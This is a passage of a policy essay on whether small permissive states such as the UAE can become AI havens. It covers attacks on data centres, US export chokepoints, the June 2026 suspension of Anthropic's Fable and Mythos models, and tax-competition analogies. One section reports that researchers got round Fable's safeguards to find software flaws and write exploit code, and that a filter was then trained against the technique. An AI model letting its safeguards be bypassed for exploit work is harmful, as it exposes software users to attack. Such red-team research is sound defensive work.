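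Six months after the first strikes, AWS admitted that it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. AWS promised news about restoring the Emirati service "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

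Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) explains that the American armed forces use some of the same commercial cloud services as banks and taxi apps, which gives an enemy a military reason to attack those services. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military commitments, blames the attacks on the Gulf states' decision to side with the United States over AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets, and G42 was one of only two companies on it that weren't American. The argument is persuasive about G42, but less so about the UAE as a whole. The country had hosted American troops for decades, and Iran would probably have fired at it even if it had no Nvidia chips.

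In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base used by American troops. Emirati officials have since been redesigning the project. Reuters' sources, who included an American official and industry executives, said that most of the campus would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Some might go underground, and those for military data might go inside mountains in the north. The plans also include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. None of this was in the original budget, and dispersal gives up some of the convenience of one huge site. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

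The war also pushed oil from about $72 a barrel to nearly $120 at its peak, and TNW concluded that large users could no longer count on cheap power even in energy-rich states. The UAE therefore had trouble guaranteeing either the safety or the cheap electricity it offers as an AI haven.

Investors have not abandoned the region. Amazon has announced up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, though most American partners have said little in public since the war began. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) argues against moving AI work out of the Gulf. But in September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for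 the 20% of the Abu Dhabi campus it planned to take. Six months earlier, the delay might have looked like ordinary negotiation, but after the strikes it also lets OpenAI wait and see before committing.

### How far the campus has got

By 8 December 2026, builders had finished the first two buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They aren't yet running at full capacity. Engineers are beginning to commission them, and G42's data centre company is preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE has built 4% of the capacity it announced nineteen months ago. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* expects the full first gigawatt in January 2028, although its most recent detailed satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war.

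The schedule is respectable for a country under attack, but it doesn't show that a haven builds much faster than other places. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to June 2025, so the two buildings took about eighteen months. Two similar buildings at Stargate's first American site, in Abilene, Texas, took about fifteen months from groundbreaking to operation. A smaller data centre in the Emirati city of Ajman is more than a year late. Parts of the United States, such as Texas, already allow this sort of construction, so a haven has less to offer than in Shulman's example.

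### Who owns the output?

American companies will use most of the campus. According to reports in May 2025, G42 would get about a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year and American companies would get the rest. G42 builds the Stargate UAE cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips there and that OpenAI will use them.

Nobody has published what the UAE earns from this, so the table gives a rough calculation. It assumes that G42 could charge the same price in Abu Dhabi as Oracle reportedly charges OpenAI in the United States. That contract is worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year. The table also uses Epoch AI's estimate that the first gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, and assumes that the equipment lasts five years.

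| One gigawatt, owned by G42 | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Payments from users | 13.3 |
| Replacing chips and buildings | −7.6 |
| Electricity | −0.8 |
| Left for wages, interest and profit | 4.9 |

If G42 owned the chips, one gigawatt would bring the UAE about $5 billion a year, a little under 1% of its GDP. The 200 megawatts now complete would bring in about $1 billion. If American companies owned the chips, the UAE would receive only rent for the buildings, perhaps $2 billion a year per gigawatt. If G42 owned one gigawatt of the finished campus and American companies owned the other four, the UAE would receive about $13 billion a year, or 2% of GDP.

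Official GDP could rise much more, because it doesn't subtract the cost of worn-out chips. Five gigawatts of computing capacity owned by G42 would raise it by up to 12%. But to match the American score on Beckley's measure, a country of 11 million needs about 18% of American GDP, so the UAE would have to multiply its output roughly tenfold.

The UAE may gain more as an investor than as a host. MGX has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, helped finance the original American Stargate project, and owns 15% of TikTok's American business. Core42 has taken 20 megawatts of data center capacity in a converted office building in Minneapolis, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). If AI greatly increases the income of people who own machines, the UAE will share in that income wherever the machines are. Any country with a large sovereign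 wealth fund could invest in the same way, however strict its own AI rules are.

### Standing and dependence

American policy has moved far enough to suggest that the UAE has gained real influence. In January 2025 the United States planned to cap chip exports to the UAE. Eighteen months later the UAE became the first Arab country in the favoured export group, with access to drones and satellites as well as computers. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to be a template for other partners. American technology companies with billions of dollars invested in Abu Dhabi will also have a strong interest in seeing it defended. Neither Singapore nor Estonia has obtained such a large change in American law.

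This is less clearly influence in Dahl's sense. Helberg defended the chip sales by saying that the United States wanted to export chips. The Trump administration was looking for foreign customers and investment, and the UAE offered both. The UAE's bargaining probably got it more chips, sooner and on better terms, but there is no sign that it changed what the United States wanted. The United States hasn't relaxed any restriction on its own companies' use of AI in response to what the UAE allows.

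The UAE has also given up some of its independence. In late 2024 it was still trying to balance relations with the United States and China, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. It has since promised to cut its AI ties with China, although Chinese driverless taxis still operate in Abu Dhabi. American officials can monitor how G42 uses its computers. At a March 2026 meeting, the United States promised continued access to chips only "with demonstrable security compliance", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

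G42's executives are now reportedly discussing selling a majority stake to American companies so that the company can keep buying chips after April 2027. TNW, citing Bloomberg's report, argues that export controls have become a way to decide who owns foreign AI companies. The talks are exploratory, and G42 declined to comment. If the talks lead to a sale, the UAE will have secured its chips by giving foreigners control of its most important AI company, and more of the profit will go abroad, as it does in Ireland.

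*Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that turmoil over American policy might still give Gulf companies an edge. If the United States did restrict data centres at home, the UAE would have the land, money and political will to take the business, much as Shulman imagined. But it would then need the American government to keep sending it chips while it undercut American rules.

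## Can larger powers cut a small state off?

A small state that runs its economy on AI depends on foreigners at nearly every step. The UAE obtained American chips with conditions attached, but it also needs models to run on them, cloud services, banks that will pay its suppliers, and protection for its buildings. The table lists who could withdraw each of these and roughly how long it would take.

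| What the state needs | Who controls it | How quickly they could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models over the internet | American developers and the US government | Hours |
| Cloud services | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Hours to days |
| International payments | The United States and the EU | Days to weeks |
| AI chips | The US government, Nvidia and TSMC | New deliveries stop at once, but installed chips work for about five more years |
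| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, the United States and Japan | New machines stop at once, and installed ones fail over months without parts and engineers |
| Physical safety | Neighbours and great powers | Hours |

A chip embargo works slowly. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal. Chinese customers kept the chips they already had. A fast-growing haven would suffer sooner, because it would need more chips every year. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, an embargo would leave it with half the planned amount after one year and an eighth after three, even if none of its old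 chips failed.

Making its own chips wouldn't protect a small state from being cut off, because only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require (The Republic of Agora, 2025).

Services can stop much faster. In July 2025 new EU sanctions led Microsoft to suspend email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns a large stake. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days. In March 2022 the EU gave SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks.

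### How control of a network becomes power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use this kind of dependence to coerce others. Many scholars had expected economic networks to spread power out. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, thought a network could have several hubs and that inequalities would shrink as other countries filled the gaps. Cutting off a trading partner also hurts the country that does it, so interdependence ought to discourage coercion.

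Farrell and Newman reply that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than anyone else. A new bank, for instance, joins the payment system that other banks already use, which makes that system even harder to avoid.

A government can exploit a hub only if it has legal authority over the hub and has laws and agencies that can make the operator obey. It can then gather information about everyone who uses the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell. The government can also shut its opponents out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

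They compare finance with the internet. The United States and its allies could read SWIFT's messages and exclude banks from the system, provided they agreed. American law also let the government obtain data from internet companies, but in 2019 it didn't let the government force those companies to cut off another country. The American economy and armed forces were just as large in both cases, so market size and military strength can't explain the difference.

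AI now looks more like finance. G42 has agreed to let American officials check who uses its computers, and in June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using a leading model. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage, and a government can have that without cutting anyone off.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government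 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was complying but disagreed with the decision.

The order didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The table shows who could use the two models, based on Anthropic's announcements and the text of a government letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

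| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The US government and Anthropic described the danger differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit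 a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Kessler said it also didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), found no precedent for using such grounds to justify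 a licence requirement that covers every foreign person worldwide.

The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's code or internal numbers. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what evidence and authority the department had relied on. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

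Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

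The order made no exception for allies or for well-regulated countries. Customers in Singapore, Estonia and the UAE lost access to Fable because of an American dispute about cybersecurity, and their own countries' AI rules could not have prevented it.

The suspension is weaker evidence that the United States would single out one small state. American companies lost access too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. The White House called the ban "a last resort" (CEPA, 2026). But an order against one small country would harm the United States much less. Anthropic could block a country more easily than it could check every user's nationality, and American developers would lose few sales.

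The United States could also restrict a country without cutting it off completely. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American models. A small state might then keep its chatbots but lose the abilities that matter most for research or defence.

### Trading data centres for access

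A month before the suspension, Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He writes mainly about "middle powers" such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are much bigger than Singapore or Estonia but have no frontier models of their own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. To do that, they need access to it.

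Tom Reed interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, on 19 June, while Fable was still offline. Leicht expects most countries without frontier models to get all of AI's risks and very few of its benefits. For example, criminals could attack a hospital with a model that the hospital's security staff can't buy, and automation could put people out of work while the profits go abroad.

His main remedy is a trade that he calls "compute-for-access":

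1. A country offers an AI developer land, electricity and permits, so that the developer can have about a gigawatt of computing capacity running within one to two years.
2. In return, the developer guarantees to sell the country every model that it sells on the American market.
3. If the US government later restricts exports, the developer has equipment worth billions of dollars at stake in the country, so it lobbies for an exemption.

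Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with the US government, which can reopen an agreement over something unrelated. He cites a technology deal with Britain in which American negotiators later brought up food standards.

This is one of the few ways in which a small state's own regulation could directly protect its access to AI. Leicht says a big data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a government that issues permits quickly has something valuable to offer. A gigawatt would also be significant to the developer, because by Leicht's estimates it is between a sixth and a fifth of the capacity that a leading American developer has scheduled. Singapore has too little land and power to offer that much, but the UAE could.

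Reed asked whether Norway or the UAE had received any such guarantee for hosting data centres. Leicht said that no deal yet included one, and that the UAE had struggled even to get permission for the chips. Reed also doubted that developers could protect their customers once the US government saw a security threat. He mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic had helped provoke the June order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials had linked to China.

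Leicht called the Fable case a "red herring" because Americans had also lost access, so it would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. He wants instead to insure against American companies being able to buy the best commercial models while foreign companies can't. For restricted models such as Mythos, he accepts that foreign governments and companies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties with China.

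This answer leaves a small state very vulnerable. A promise of equal treatment wouldn't have given Singapore any more time with Fable. American organisations also regained access to Mythos first, which suggests that foreigners would wait longer whenever the government treats a model as a security matter.

Reed asked why dependence would be so bad if American companies kept selling Europeans better and cheaper products. Leicht agreed that living standards might not suffer much, but he worries about relative power. The United States could cut a European country off with little harm to itself, and the country could threaten nothing comparable in return. In the long run, it might be unable to refuse a demand for a military base or a natural resource. Small states have always lived with something like this imbalance, so they have less independence to lose than France or Germany. But that also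 means a haven could become very rich without gaining power.

### The cost of building a frontier model

The alternative to buying access is to build a frontier model. Leicht's informed guess in *The Moonshot* (2026) is that a group of middle powers could do this for about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates add up to roughly the same total.

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
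| Rented and requisitioned computers until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Lower energy bills and other payments to limit public opposition | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Some items in Leicht's budget look too low. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, and at $60 per megawatt-hour, one year's electricity would cost about $3 billion, as much as Leicht allows for electricity over the whole project. But correcting these items wouldn't change the total much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

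Spread over four years, the $500 billion project would cost $125 billion a year, or 22% of GDP for either Singapore or the UAE. The total is more than ten times Estonia's annual GDP. The UAE might be able to pay, since its sovereign wealth funds hold well over $1 trillion, but it would still need about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. The UAE can reportedly get at most 500,000 a year, so collecting them would take six years, or thirty using only G42's one-fifth share.

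Leicht thinks only a coalition could do it, probably starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. Estonia would take part as an EU member. Leicht would let other countries contribute money in return for guaranteed access, but without full voting rights. A rich small state might find that attractive.

Reed suggested a cheaper plan, in which the coalition would stay a few months behind the Americans and release its models openly, so that the best open model would no longer be Chinese. Leicht replied that the Americans would object because terrorists and hostile states would get every dangerous capability a few months after American companies developed it. American companies would also have only a few months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. He added that followers learn a lot by studying the leaders' models, which they couldn't do if the leaders stopped releasing them.

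Reed also asked how the coalition could stop the United States from wrecking the project. Leicht admitted this was a serious danger. The US government could impose tariffs, share less intelligence with its allies, or withhold chips and the AI coding agents that now do much of a developer's work. He doesn't expect the project to happen, partly because he thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that the high cost could become an excuse for doing nothing.

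### Does cheaper training help?

Training a single model costs far less than $500 billion. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

An advanced Nvidia chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. The time needed is therefore

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2.5 × 10^15) = 10^11 chip-seconds,

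or about three months for 13,000 chips. At $4 an hour for each chip, the run would cost around $110 million. Even Estonia could afford that, and G42 already has permission to buy more than enough hardware.

But this covers only the training run. A developer also has to pay for researchers, data, failed experiments and coding agents. Leicht makes the same objection to the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models. Developers keep many of their algorithms secret, so a newcomer without Anthropic's methods would probably need many more operations to get the same result.

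So cheap training is unlikely to put a small state at the frontier, but it makes a complete cut-off much harder. No government can take back an open model that people have already downloaded. CFR's *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that foreigners now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

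Many of the uses a regulatory haven would permit don't need the newest model, so one that is a few months old may be good enough. Losing access to Fable would then do much less harm than losing the supply of chips. But if the gap between open models and the frontier grows, as Leicht expects, rivals with stricter rules but much better models might outperform the haven.

### Becoming hard to replace

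A country can also discourage others from cutting it off by supplying something they need. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which go into cars, weapons and electronics, and the United States soon agreed to a truce. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes that deal as the point when the United States began to face the kind of pressure it had long applied to others.

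RSIS similarly recommends that small states embed themselves in critical parts of the AI supply chain, so that larger powers would lose more by coercing them. The best examples are ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, though both places have far more people than Singapore or Estonia. AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 process in 2025, and Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives projections of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies would find it very hard to replace TSMC. They have reserved much of its capacity in contracts lasting several years, which would also make it very hard for a newcomer to get chips.

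Leicht suggests using such positions as a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition's project, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. This would threaten Nvidia's business, so Nvidia would press the US government to give way. Nobody has tried this, and Leicht calls it a highly risky bet.

Past experience is not very encouraging for small states. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld a licence for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, so the larger power used a chokepoint that the smaller one controlled. ASML also makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, which gives the US government leverage over the company. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, partly because American governments want to depend less on Taiwan. If production there grows enough, Taiwan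 will lose some of its leverage.

ASML and TSMC owe their positions mainly to long-term investment and engineering skill, not AI regulation, though both also needed stable, competent governments. The Dutch company Philips co-founded ASML in 1984. American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography, and ASML then spent about two decades and more than €6 billion turning it into a product. In 1987, the Taiwanese government provided nearly half of TSMC's initial capital and Philips just over a quarter. Taiwan had already licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. One could trace ASML back to the permissive Dutch patent policy of the nineteenth century, which let Philips start out making light bulbs without a licence from Edison, but that policy took over ninety years to lead to ASML.

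Some of the RSIS examples would give a small state much less leverage. Singapore's data centres are useful to Amazon and Google, but when Singapore stopped approving new ones, developers went across the strait to Johor. Switzerland's drug companies are harder to replace because their knowledge would take many years to reproduce.

Chatham House advises countries to specialise in one or two areas and trade what they offer there for guaranteed access to models or compute. It also wants governments to be able to stop foreigners from buying companies with important AI capabilities. Leicht agrees, and worries that the owners of advanced factories will sell to American investors before they realise how valuable AI will make those factories. This advice conflicts with the haven strategy of welcoming foreign capital on easy terms. A haven that lets foreigners buy everything may grow faster at first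 but end up with nothing to bargain with.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that middle powers could instead threaten to stop sending AI chips to the United States and turn to China if the Americans denied them frontier models. That would be a serious threat from Taiwan or South Korea. Singapore can keep the option of turning to China by staying on good terms with both powers, but the UAE gave up much of that option when it promised to cut its AI ties with China.

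Qatar shows that a small state can withstand a blockade when it has something others need. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt closed their borders and airspace to it and issued thirteen demands. About 40% of Qatar's food had been coming overland from Saudi Arabia. Qatar brought in supplies through Oman, Turkey and Iran, and paid for them with gas exports, which continued throughout. Even the UAE kept buying Qatari gas through a pipeline. The blockade ended in January 2021 without Qatar accepting the demands. Qatar was able to hold out because it had an enormous gas field, large savings and an American air base, none of which had much to do with regulation.

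### Could a rival use force?

A great power that couldn't stop a small state by withholding supplies might attack it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a state to begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It could then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally bomb them.

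"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state trying to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. The paper argues that this already describes relations between the great powers, because data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

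Critics include the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They mainly doubt that a state could tell how close its rival was to dominance, that an attack would delay the rival for long, and that anyone would risk war with a nuclear power on such uncertain evidence.

These objections are much less reassuring for a small state. The United States can estimate a haven's computing power from its chip imports, and satellites can watch the few large sites where the chips must be installed. China or the United States could continue training elsewhere after losing a data centre, but Singapore has very little land for spare ones. The UAE has more land, and has been redesigning its campus since Iran's strikes. Most importantly, a small state usually cannot retaliate on the same scale, so the threat is not mutual.

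An attack can still backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. A secret AI programme would be harder to run, because it would need tens of thousands of imported chips and a great deal of electricity. But staff could send copies of a trained model abroad before an attack, so destroying the data centre wouldn't necessarily destroy the model.

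The state that supplies the chips would rarely need to use force. Even if a haven's economy doubled every year, it would need about three years to reach 13% of the output of a supplier fifty times its size, and the supplier could stop chip deliveries with a letter at any point. A hostile state that supplies nothing the haven needs is more likely to use force. Iran attacked data centres in the UAE because of a wider war, when the UAE was not close to dominating any other state.

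An alliance can deter such an attack, as NATO membership is meant to do for Estonia. But the ally best able to protect a haven is the United States, which also controls the haven's supply of chips and its access to most frontier models. If the haven came close to matching American power, the United States would have much less reason to keep providing protection, chips or model access.

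## Would one permissive state push others to deregulate?

If a haven made stricter countries change their rules, as Shulman expects, it would have influence in Dahl's sense even without catching up to them in total output. The usual mechanism is regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep business. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which states keep weakening their rules for fear of losing business to each other.

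### A game with two states

Suppose two countries of equal size, A and B, each have an AI industry worth $4 billion a year. Lax rules cause $2 billion a year of harm in the country that adopts them, for example through accidents and fraud. If only one country is lax, $3 billion of the other's industry moves there. The table shows the value of each country's industry minus the harm, in billions of dollars a year.

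| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 5 |
| A is lax | A 5, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Both countries do better when both are strict than when both are lax. But A gains a billion by being lax whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if B is strict and 2 instead of 1 if B is lax. B has the same incentive, so both choose to be lax and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

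If m is the value of the business that moves and h is the harm, a country gains m − h by loosening its rules, whether or not the other country has already done so. With h fixed at 2, the outcome depends on m.

| Situation | m | Gain from loosening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business moves easily | 3 | 1 | Both become lax |
| Business can hardly move | 1 | −1 | Both stay strict |
| Strict countries shut out products made under lax rules | −1 | −3 | Both stay strict, and a lax country would lose companies |

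The countries can also stay strict in the first situation if they deal with each other year after year. Suppose each would respond to the other's loosening by becoming lax permanently. A country that loosened first would then gain an extra $1 billion in the first year and lose $2 billion in every later year. Both would stay strict as long as they valued next year's money at more than a third of this year's. The threat of becoming lax is much less convincing with dozens of countries, some of them hard to monitor.

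### Why small states undercut

Now suppose B is a fiftieth of A's size, with an AI industry worth $80 million and potential harm of $40 million. If B loosens its rules and attracts just 5% of A's industry, it gains $200 million of business. After subtracting the $40 million in harm, it ends up with $240 million, three times what it had. B's total harm is small because it has few people. If some of the harm crosses borders, such as when a criminal uses a badly guarded model abroad, most of it falls on other countries.

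A has lost $200 million, but it would have to accept $2 billion of harm to win that back, so it stays strict. A would have reason to deregulate too only if B attracted half of A's industry, which is 25 times as much industry as B started with. Being small makes undercutting attractive to a state, but it also makes the undercutting easier for larger states to ignore.

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, analysed how differences in size affect tax competition. Hebous and Keen (2021), in *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation*, extend their model to companies that report profits wherever the tax is lower. The small country's revenue is

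t × (π + (T − t) × Π ÷ δ),

where t and T are the tax rates in the small and large countries, π and Π are the profits earned there, and δ is higher when moving profits on paper is more expensive. For an illustration, let companies earn $20 billion in the small country and $1,000 billion in the large one, and let each percentage point of difference in rates move 2% of the large country's profits (δ = 0.5). Both governments simply want as much revenue as possible.

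| | Small country's rate | Small country's revenue | Large country's rate | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country matches the large one | 33.7% | $7 billion | 33.7% | $337 billion |
| Each chooses its own best rate | 17.3% | $60 billion | 33.7% | $227 billion |
| They agree on a minimum of 20% | 20% | $64 billion | 35% | $245 billion |
| They agree on a single rate of 25% | 25% | $5 billion | 25% | $250 billion |

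The small country gives up about half the revenue from its own companies by undercutting, but still collects nine times as much overall. A single rate for both countries would eliminate the revenue it gains this way. A modest minimum rate still lets it offer a discount and lets the large country raise its own rate, so both gain. Kanbur and Keen reached the same conclusions about harmonisation and minimum rates.

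In this example, a third of the large country's profits move to a country one-fiftieth its size. This is possible because profits on paper need no physical space. A haven for data centres or robot factories needs land and electricity, so it can take far less of a large country's business.

A permissive state also needs a competent government. Dhammika Dharmapala and James Hines estimate in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* that a typical country of under a million people has a 26% chance of being a tax haven if its governance is as good as Brazil's, and a 61% chance if it is as good as Portugal's. Their data on American companies suggest that low taxes attract much more investment to well-governed countries. In tax, permissiveness and regulatory quality seem to reinforce each other.

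### What happened to corporate tax

Corporate tax is the best-documented case of such competition. The average rate among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001, according to *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2002). The OECD reports that it had fallen to 24.1% by 2025.

Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied corporate tax rates in 21 countries between 1982 and 1999. They found that governments reacted to one another's rates only where they let capital cross their borders freely. They attribute nearly all of the fall in rates that their model predicts to the removal of capital controls. This fits the game above, where competition depends on how easily business can move.

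Hebous and Keen report that when the average foreign tax rate falls by one percentage point, an advanced country cuts its own by 0.34 to 0.67 points. In a wider sample that includes developing countries, the cut is 0.25 to 0.3 points. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found that governments compete, though the results vary with a study's method and how it treats country size.

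Because countries respond to a one-point cut by cutting less than a full point themselves, each round of cuts is smaller than the last, and the cutting stops before rates reach zero. Competition can still make the total cut larger. If every country had its own reason to cut by one point, and each then responded to the others, rates would fall by about 1.5 points at the low estimate (1 ÷ (1 − 0.34)) and about 3 points at the high one (1 ÷ (1 − 0.67)).

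A tax cut by a small state lowers the average foreign rate much less than the same cut by a large one. *Does trade liberalization trigger tax competition?* (Exbrayat, 2016) found that OECD governments seem to adjust their rates towards those of more populous countries. If governments weight foreign rates by output, a ten-point cut by Singapore, which produces 0.5% of world output, would lower the average by 0.05 points. Other advanced countries would then cut their own rates by 0.02 or 0.03 points. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, made the same cut, the average would fall by 2.5 points and they would cut theirs by roughly one or two points.

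Governments can also compete in less visible ways. Ducept and Godar (2025), in *Declining Effective Tax Rates of Multinationals*, counted changes to company tax in the EU between 2014 and 2022. They found 31 cuts in the main rate and 10 increases, but 141 reforms that reduced the share of profits subject to tax, such as deductions for research. Another 69 reforms increased that share, excluding anti-avoidance measures initiated by the EU or the OECD. Someone looking for a race to the bottom in AI law would similarly have to count exemptions, delays and lenient enforcement as well as repealed statutes.

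Ducept and Godar also warn that governments may have cut taxes because they had adopted the same economic ideas, which would look much like competition in the data. Left-wing governments were less likely to cut rates, so governments still had some choice despite the pressure.

The decline in corporate tax rates has stopped for now. Across the much larger group of countries taking part in the OECD's tax negotiations, the average rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, and was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026). Governments still collect substantial revenue from company taxes, which came to 3.6% of GDP in high-income countries in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

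Expectations of the 15% global minimum tax may have helped to stop the fall, according to an earlier OECD report cited by the tax news site Regfollower (2024). If a haven charges a large multinational 5%, the company's home government can collect the other ten percentage points. The company saves nothing and the haven gives up revenue, so the haven has good reason to charge the full 15% itself. The UAE, the Bahamas, Barbados and Bermuda have all adopted a domestic top-up tax of this kind, according to the Tax Foundation. Large states thus made undercutting less profitable without cutting their own rates. They have since weakened the minimum tax by agreeing in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other governments charge on profits earned outside their borders.

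### Delaware

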